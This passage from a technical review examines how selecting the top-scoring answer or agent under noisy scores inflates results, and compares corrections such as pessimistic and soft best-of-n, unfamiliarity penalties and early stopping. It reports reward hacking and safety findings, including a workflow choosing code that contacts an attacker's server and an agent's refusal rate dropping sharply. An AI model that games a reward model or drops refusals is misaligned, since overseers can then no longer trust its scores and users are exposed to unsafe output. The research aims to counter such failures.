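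The winning workflow wrote three answers and chose one. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favour a more detailed answer even if it was more dangerous. In one case, the workflow chose working code for contacting an attacker's server over a version that only printed messages. The search had not scored refusals, so the result fits the second step of the safety argument.

The researchers did not report refusal rates for the workflows that lost, so the result doesn't show that picking the top scorer caused the change. Agents can also become less safe without this kind of selection. In another experiment by the same researchers, an agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it received a summary of strategies from its earlier coding tasks.

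Other evidence suggests the opposite. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that recent ones broke rules much less often in simulated customer service. The most capable model from each company complied best. Developers had presumably chosen these models partly for their high scores, so selecting for capability does not always make rule-breaking more common. But developers also train models to follow rules, and the study can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of selection.

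It also reveals little about rare disasters. Its basic test ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each, and even if all 130 runs were independent and none failed severely, the true rate of severe failure could still be about 2.3%. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes agent failures as mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic.

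None of these studies compares top-scoring agents with agents drawn at random from the same pool, which would be the most direct test of the argument. Such a test would have to be very large to detect a difference in rare failures. If selection raised the rate of severe failures from one to two in 1,000 runs, researchers would need about 23,500 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

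## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

The right correction depends on where the error comes from. Running a candidate more often reduces errors that change from run to run, but it does not correct a reward model that consistently scores long answers too high. A selector can measure the candidates better, lower the scores that are less reliable, or rely less on which score is highest.

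### More candidates or more runs?

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With a fixed budget, the extra runs leave fewer for other candidates.

Suppose a selector has 1,024 runs to divide among candidates. The candidates' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a single run is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows the results when every candidate gets the same number of runs.

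| Candidates | Runs each | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 64 | 2.0 | 1.58 |
| 32 | 32 | 2.5 | 1.69 |
| 64 | 16 | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 4 | 6.3 | 1.26 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 13.4 | 0.79 |

A pool of about 32 candidates is best. As the pool grows beyond that, the top score keeps rising but the selected output gets worse, so the scores can't be used to find the right pool size.

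Repeated runs help less if part of the error stays the same every time, because more runs can't remove that part. If each candidate also has a fixed scoring error with a standard deviation of 1, the best choice in the table becomes 64 candidates with 16 runs each, and the winner's true value drops to about 1.35.

### Spending the runs on the leaders

Equal division wastes runs on candidates that are clearly behind. In the same example, the selector could give 128 candidates 4 runs each, keep the top 8, and divide the remaining 512 runs equally among them, 64 each. If the selector picks the winner using only these new runs, the winner's true value averages about 2.0, compared with 1.69 for the best equal division.

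The finalists' first-round scores average 4.3, but their true values average 0.9. Scoring the finalists again on new runs removes this inflation. Picking the best of the eight on those runs then inflates the winner's score by about 0.3, so an unbiased estimate of its value needs another set of runs after the choice.

Jaśkowski and Kotłowski compared their adaptive method, which gives more evaluations to close contenders, with dividing evaluations equally among candidates. Equal division needed between 1.5 and 171 times as many evaluations to match what the adaptive method achieved with 8,192. The difference was largest with 4,096 candidates and little noise, where dividing 8,192 evaluations equally gives each candidate only two.

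Even this method does worse when the pool is too large. When the noise was eight times the spread in quality, its selections were best with 512 candidates and worse with 1,024, because it has to evaluate every candidate at least once. Discarding half of the larger pool at random would have improved the result. A benchmark procedure that was given the true distributions avoided the problem by ignoring most of the candidates.

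Splitting a small budget does not always help, as the select-then-confirm rule in Hu and Tang's loops showed.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Shrinkage corrects noisy scores if the selector knows enough about the candidates and their errors. A simpler rule subtracts from each score a multiple of the estimated standard deviation of its error. In the earlier pool of 50 precise and 50 noisy candidates, the top scorers of the two classes averaged 2.5 and 5.0, although the precise one had twice the true value. Their errors had standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, so subtracting two standard deviations leaves 1.5 and 1.0, which correctly ranks the precise candidate first. But if the selector believed that the standard deviation was 0.5 for both classes, it would subtract 1 from each score and still choose the noisy candidate.

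A reward model doesn't report how large its error is on a given answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use unfamiliarity as a substitute, since a reward model is more likely to misjudge answers unlike those it learned from. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect ordinary answers from the language model. Nobody has to label them as right or wrong.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer, meaning the numbers in one of its middle layers.
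3. For a new answer, use the network's squared prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity.
4. Put this measure and the reward score on the same scale, subtract a multiple of the measure from the score, and choose the answer with the highest result.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. The small network was trained only on school mathematics (GSM8K), so competition mathematics (MATH-500) and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard were new to it. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

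| Questions | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With 512 answers, the penalty improved accuracy on all three sets. The combined score also beat the reward model alone at its best n, but only on GSM8K. On the other two sets, adding the reward model lowered accuracy compared with choosing the most familiar answer alone.

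Some of the gain may come from answer format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was wrong and didn't present its result in the required form. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another example, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

The penalty requires about as much computation per answer as the reward score. Its weight matters but doesn't need precise tuning. On GSM8K, final accuracy was 80.2% when the penalty had 60% of the total weight and 81.0% when it had 80%, but only 72.5% when it had 20%.

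The method works less well when the predictor is too good at predicting the reward model, because a predictor that is accurate even on unusual answers no longer flags them as unusual. Larger predictors had about half the error of small ones, but final accuracy was 78–80% with the larger predictors and 81–82% with the small ones.

This kind of penalty also misses errors on familiar answers. If a language model often writes long answers and the reward model overrates length, those answers look ordinary and keep their inflated scores. The safety filter in the robot study failed for a similar reason. The penalty also lowers the scores of excellent but unusual answers.

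### Limiting what a high score can gain

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, leave the scores alone and limit how much a high score improves an answer's chances. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, has a setting that controls its caution, here called γ. It does the following:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, score − c)/γ over all the answers equals 1.
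3. Go through the answers one at a time, accept each with a probability proportional to its lead over the cutoff, and return the first one accepted.

Answers that score below the cutoff c never win. Above it, selection makes an answer (score − c)/γ times as common as it was in the model's own output, so doubling an answer's margin over the cutoff doubles its chance of winning. This factor does not keep growing with n, whereas best-of-n can make a rare answer up to n times as common.

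This leads to a guarantee. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. Let C measure how much more often an ideal selector would return its preferred answers than the language model writes them. If n is large enough, the method's expected true value falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + γC + ε²/γ.

None of these terms grows with n, so results may still decline as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The corresponding limit for best-of-n contains √(nε²), and Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss from best-of-n does grow this way.

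The strength of the guarantee depends on γ. The ideal value is about ε/√C, but ε and C are unknown when the selection is made. Huang and colleagues compared the method at its best γ with best-of-8,192. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over single answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n |
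|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and was never more than a point behind. But the margins of error on MMLU and MATH are about 4 to 6 points, so the clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because its γ was tuned while best-of-n was fixed at 8,192 answers, even where fewer would have worked better.

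### Choosing less strictly

Soft best-of-n picks the final answer at random from the candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If β stays fixed, generating more candidates eventually stops making the selection more extreme.

The earlier RAMO reward model example, where incorrect answers had the wider spread of scores, shows the effect. If we again assume that scores are normally distributed, the rules compare as follows.

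| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answer | 50% |
| Highest score among 10,000 | 8% |
| Soft best-of-n among 10,000, β = 1.3 | 69% |
| Pessimistic method among 10,000, γ = 0.3 | 75% |
| Highest score among 8 | 75% |

The pessimistic method does better than soft selection because soft selection's exponential weights still favour the very highest scores, most of which belong to incorrect answers. Neither method beats drawing eight answers, which takes less than a thousandth of the compute. All three corrections also depend on a well-chosen setting. With β = 2.6, soft selection from a very large pool is no better than a random choice, and with γ = 0.0016, the pessimistic method picks a correct answer only 35% of the time.

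Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their simulated robot, which chose among 75 actions at each decision. They divided the scores by a typical spread between candidates and tested β at 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. The table shows the setting they highlight for each fault in the scoring program.

| Fault | β | Completed safely, highest score | Completed safely, soft | Violations, highest score | Violations, soft |
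|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too strong | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Arm too weak | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Wrong positions | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The changes all go in the right direction, but each figure comes from 600 runs, so a gain of about 4 points in safe completion is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. Highlighting the best of four settings also slightly inflates the gains.

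These settings are also fairly strict. At β = 8, an action that trails the leader by half the typical spread is only 2% as likely to be chosen, so soft selection mainly affects near-ties. With both arm faults, soft selection completed more runs safely than strict selection did with an accurate simulation (49.8%), so correcting for the fault can't be the whole explanation. The scores cover only the next five steps, so the top score may be a poor guide even when the simulation is accurate.

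At β = 0.5, selection lost most of its benefit over taking a single action. Khattar and colleagues also changed the relative weights of safety and progress in the score. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with the arm simulated as too strong, this raised safe completions under soft selection from 34 to 43 out of 50. Over a wider set of cases, it barely changed safe completion when the arm was too strong, and it made both measures worse when the arm was too weak.

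### Tuning on labelled answers

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n or β using answers that have both reward-model scores and known true values. It looks for the setting with the highest expected true value.

They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers for each prompt, 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest scorer. The user then tunes one continuous setting, μ, instead of both n and β. If scores are uniformly distributed, as percentiles are, the result is almost the same as ideal exponential weighting, and its divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 higher for the same expected score.

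Best-of-n can be tuned without a new experiment for every n, because one labelled pool can provide an estimate for each n if every answer gets the best-of-n weight described earlier. When n is large, a few top answers carry nearly all the weight, so the estimates become unreliable in the range where reward hacking is most likely. With 1,000 labelled answers, the estimate for n = 8 is about as precise as one from 230 independent winners, but the estimate for n = 1,000 is only about as precise as one from two.

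HedgeTune's search is easy if the true value has at most one turning point, as Khalaf and colleagues state in their theorem. In cases like the earlier counterexample, a search that stopped at the first peak would miss a higher one.

The same n also has to work for many questions, so any choice is a compromise, and a value tuned on easy questions may be wrong for hard ones.

### Adapting to the upper tail

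The method in *Best-of-Tails* adjusts the selection rule to each prompt without using labels. It draws N answers, puts their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimates the tail index κ from about the top √N of them. It then calculates

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is a typical value of κ, such as the median over many prompts, and draws an answer with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)β × score)^(1/(α−1)).

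As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n, which uses exponential weights. At α = 2, the weights rise only linearly with the score. With β = 10, an answer scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

A larger κ means that more answers score close to the maximum. The method strongly favours these answers when there are few of them, and relies less on the differences between them when there are many. The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, but this is a different use of the term from the power-law tails discussed earlier.

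The researchers tested the method with three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using up to 1,024 answers per question. As the number of answers grew, performance with ordinary and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while linear weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher peaks than linear weighting and avoided the decline. But the paper's linear rule lacks the cutoff in Huang and colleagues' method, so it always gives poor answers some chance of being selected. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adapting to the tail beats the full pessimistic method.

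According to the paper, the tail estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and several humps in the scores can distort it. More fundamentally, one can't tell from the shape of the tail what produced it. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-n can keep improving even with a heavy tail if correct answers dominate that tail. In that case, caution only reduces accuracy.

### Stopping before the wrong answers take over

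Yano and colleagues try to infer which answers are correct from the scores alone. As answers arrive, they fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treat the group with the higher mean as correct. If the lower-mean group has the wider spread, they estimate the crossover point n* with the formula given earlier. They stop sampling once they have at least 32 answers and the count has reached n*, then choose the highest-scoring answer.

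The table shows the results with a budget of 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | Hacking cases, no stopping | Hacking cases, early stopping | All instances, no stopping | All instances, early stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.7% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 17.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 4.9% | 8.6% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% |
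| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 5.7% | 11.6% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% |

The rule reduced the number of answers generated by a fifth to a third, with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it did little to prevent reward hacking. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy in the hacking cases rose from 3.7% to 7.9%. Always stopping at 32 answers would have raised it to 15.8%, but would have reduced accuracy over all instances to 32.6%.

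The effect is modest partly because the rule often doesn't stop sampling. The savings at successive budgets imply that it had stopped on only about 29% of instances by the end, although 71% meet its conditions when one knows which answers are correct. In some instances where it didn't stop, the predicted crossover may lie beyond 8,192 answers. In others, the two fitted groups may not match correct and incorrect answers, for example when the model gets every answer wrong.

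Stopping can do harm in the 1.4% of instances where the theory predicts that accuracy will fall and then recover. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point would reduce that share to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of instances in which the rule could prevent hacking from 71% to 57%.

### Matching the correction to the variance

When high scores reflect real quality, a cautious correction has little error to remove and may discard the best candidates. The table lists the situations each correction suits and its drawbacks.

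| Correction | Variance it suits | What it needs to know | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, mostly for the leaders | Run-to-run variation and other errors that change with each scoring | Which candidates are still close to the lead | Runs that could have tested more candidates |
| Final choice on fresh data | Luck in the earlier scores | Which data the search has already used | Part of the data or budget |
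| Shrinkage | Scores with unequal amounts of noise | The average and spread of true values, and the size of each error | Some exceptional candidates, if those estimates are wrong |
| Penalty for unfamiliarity | Errors on unusual answers | What ordinary answers look like | Good answers that are unusual |
| Pessimistic or soft selection | Overrated answers among the highest scorers | A suitable γ or β | Some of the benefit of an accurate score |
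| Tuning n or β | A decline that starts at a similar point on similar questions | True values for a sample of answers | The best setting for each individual question |
| Adapting to the tail | Upper tails that differ between prompts | At least 50 or so scores per prompt | Accuracy, when a crowded top consists of good answers |
| Early stopping | Incorrect answers with a wider spread of scores | Scores that separate into correct and incorrect groups | Improvements that come only with more answers |
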